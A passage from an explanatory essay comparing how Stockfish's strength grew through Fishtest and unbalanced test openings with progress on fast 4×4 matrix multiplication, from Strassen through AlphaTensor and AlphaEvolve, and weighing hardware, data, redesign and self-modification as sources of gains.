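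Stockfish's *Creating my first test* explains that maintainers also review the code of changes that pass testing, and may reject a small gain that adds too much complexity. Fishtest can tune numbers in the code automatically by playing a slightly higher value against a slightly lower one and moving the number towards the winning value. But people choose which numbers to tune, and the tuning rule stays fixed, so this is not self-modification.

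### When almost every game is a draw

As the programs improved, ordinary openings became a poor test. According to the Stockfish FAQ, strong engines of similar strength draw nearly all their games when they start from balanced positions. Its example is a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner is clearly better, but its score of 58.5% amounts to a lead of only about 60 Elo points.

Testers responded by starting games from positions that favour one side. Pohl filtered his widely used collection, UHO, from games between humans. According to *Strategies for Testing with UHO Openings and Bullet Time Controls*, a discussion among testers, Stockfish's developers then built a much larger collection, mostly from games on the website Lichess. The organisers of the Top Chess Engine Championship also choose such openings. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*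 recommends them for strong engines but recommends balanced openings for weaker engines, which still make enough mistakes to produce decisive games.

In Pohl's 27,000 games, White won 36.4%, Black won 0.1% and the rest were draws. To keep the comparison fair, the engines play each opening twice and swap colours. If White wins both games, the pair is tied. A stronger engine pulls ahead by winning with White and drawing with Black.

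*Useful data* shows how much difference the openings make. In 35,840 pairs from each set of openings, with one minute per side plus 0.6 seconds per move, version 17 played version 14:

| Openings | Pairs won by version 17 | Tied pairs | Pairs won by version 14 | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More balanced | 13,475 | 22,234 | 131 | 72 |
| Unbalanced | 30,376 | 5,269 | 195 | 164 |

Version 17 won about 99% of the decisive pairs in both sets. The unbalanced openings mainly raised the share of decisive pairs, from 38% to 85%, so the doubled Elo lead does not mean that version 17's advantage had doubled. The Stockfish project also uses a measure based on the ratio of pair wins to losses, which depends much less on the openings. That measure gives 205 points for the more balanced set and 221 for the unbalanced one.

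This suggests that unbalanced openings mainly make the tests more sensitive. A tied pair of games gives developers little evidence about which version is better, much as a group of rollouts with identical scores gives GRPO no training signal. With fewer ties, developers can detect a small gain in fewer games.

The openings do make defending as Black harder, though. Stockfish almost never loses to an engine of similar strength from a balanced position, but in Pohl's games Black lost more than a third of the time. Winning as White became easier, and since each engine plays both sides, its average score against an equal opponent stays at 50%.

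The test games do not update the network's weights, so they are not training problems in the usual sense. But they determine which changes are kept, and a change that helps only in quiet, equal positions may never be accepted. Over hundreds of changes, unbalanced openings could lead the program to develop a different kind of skill. A direct test would run the selection process twice, once with each kind of opening, and give the balanced version enough extra games to make up for its draws. If both programs then did equally well on a third set of openings, the unbalanced openings would have helped only to measure the changes, without affecting the kind of skill the program developed.

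Whether Stockfish is still improving also depends on the measure. Its results from the normal starting position against similar engines can barely rise further, even if it is still far from perfect play. But it has become much more efficient. In fast games, version 14 needs about six times as much thinking time to match version 17. For slower games, the project estimates a factor of 16, but this is an extrapolation, because the largest time advantage in the published results is eightfold and version 14 still lost with it.

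### From 49 multiplications to 48

A matrix is a grid of numbers. The usual method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes only seven, but more additions. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 grid of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying his method to the grid, and again to each multiplication of two blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

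Small savings add up when this is repeated on larger blocks. If a 4 × 4 method needs $m$ multiplications, the number needed for $n$ × $n$ matrices grows in proportion to $n^{\log_4 m}$. Reducing $m$ from 49 to 48 lowers the exponent from 2.807 to 2.792. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, this means about 12% fewer multiplications, although the extra additions can cancel out the benefit on a real computer.

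For 2 × 2 matrices, mathematicians have proved that seven is the minimum. For 4 × 4 matrices the minimum is unknown, and a 2003 proof by Markus Bläser rules out only methods with fewer than 34 multiplications. The target has therefore stayed the same since 1969, but there may still be a lot of room for improvement:

| Year | Source | Multiplications | Works for |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Usual method | 64 | All ordinary numbers |
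| 1969 | Strassen | 49 | All ordinary numbers |
| 2022 | AlphaTensor | 47 | Arithmetic with only 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0 |
| 2025 | AlphaEvolve | 48 | Complex numbers |
| 2025 | Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic | 48 | Also without complex numbers |

The table covers methods that also work when the entries are blocks, where the order of the factors matters. If the entries are single numbers, the order does not matter, and Abraham Waksman had already published a method with 46 multiplications in 1970. His method cannot be applied repeatedly to blocks, so it does not give the same savings for large matrices.

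AlphaTensor, which Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2022, turned the search for faster matrix multiplication into a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional grid of numbers representing the matrix product. Each move stands for one multiplication and subtracts a simple pattern from the grid, and the player tries to turn every number to zero in as few moves as possible. The program combined a neural network with a search over possible moves, as AlphaZero does. It also practised on artificial examples that the researchers made by adding up random moves, so each example had a known solution.

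AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication method works only in the restricted arithmetic in the table. In that arithmetic, AlphaTensor also lowered the number of multiplications for 5 × 5 matrices from 98 to 96. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer presented a method that needs 95. Their search made small changes to known methods and used no neural network, so a self-learning system was not the only way to make progress.

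AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, uses language models to rewrite a program that searches for multiplication methods. An automatic evaluator runs each version and records the lowest number of multiplications it reaches and how many of its random starts reach that number. Without the second figure, every program that found a method with 49 multiplications would look equally good, even if one found it far more reliably. Like unbalanced openings in chess, the second figure makes small improvements visible without changing the task.

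AlphaEvolve's method with 48 multiplications uses complex numbers. Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic soon transformed it into one that uses only fractions and works in any number system that allows division by two.

### Dividing up the gains

The available evidence allows only a rough division for either task:

| Source of gains | Stockfish since 2016 | 4 × 4 matrices since 1969 |
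|---|---|---|
| Faster hardware | No direct effect in matches on equal machines | Probably important, but unmeasured |
| More training data | Part of the gain since 2020 | Helped to train AlphaTensor |
| Outside redesign | Nearly all of the gain before 2020, and part of it since | New search methods |
| Harder challenges | Possibly some, through Leela and the openings | None in the target itself |
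| Self-modification | None | Some, depending on where the system ends |

Faster hardware makes any version of Stockfish stronger. In an older test, the program gained 179 points by using eight processor threads instead of one, which is more than the gap between versions 14 and 17. But the published gains between releases are measured in matches on equal machines, so faster hardware can only have contributed to them indirectly, by allowing more test games and larger training runs.

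The training data is harder to classify. Stockfish's network learns from fixed collections of positions scored by Leela, which learned to evaluate positions by playing ever stronger versions of itself. Part of Stockfish's gain may therefore depend on harder challenges that Leela faced. But Stockfish's first network learned from Stockfish's own searches and already beat the handwritten formula by a wide margin, so that gain did not require data from a better program.

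AlphaEvolve used language models to rewrite a program that searches for multiplication methods. If the models and the program count as one system, that system modified part of itself, but the program alone did not. AlphaEvolve could also revise some of the instructions for its own language models, and its matrix multiplication results got worse when the researchers switched this off. Nobody had to supply a harder target in either case.

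The two records differ in what improved. Stockfish is a single program improved through many small changes, and its rating only measures its strength relative to other programs. The matrix record is a series of answers from different people and programs. Each new method can be checked exactly with algebra, but a count that stays at 49 for decades does not show whether the searchers are getting closer to 48.

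### How far the two cases generalise

These records show that a task with unchanging rules can keep producing gains for a long time. They are weak evidence of how common this is, since both tasks attracted attention partly because they kept yielding results. Checkers also had unchanging rules, but its best programs could not improve further once they could no longer lose.

Both tasks also have unusually good verifiers. A computer can score a chess game or check a multiplication method without human judgement, as often as the budget allows. A system that writes legal advice has no comparable test, so its developers might miss an improvement as small as those Fishtest accepts. Other projects with good verifiers may still lack chess's large supply of volunteers and computers.

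Neither case shows what a narrow system can do if people leave it alone. Stockfish does not learn from the games it plays, so a copy of version 7 is no stronger on the same computer today than it was in 2016. The gains came from the combination of the program, its testing network and the people who kept proposing changes.
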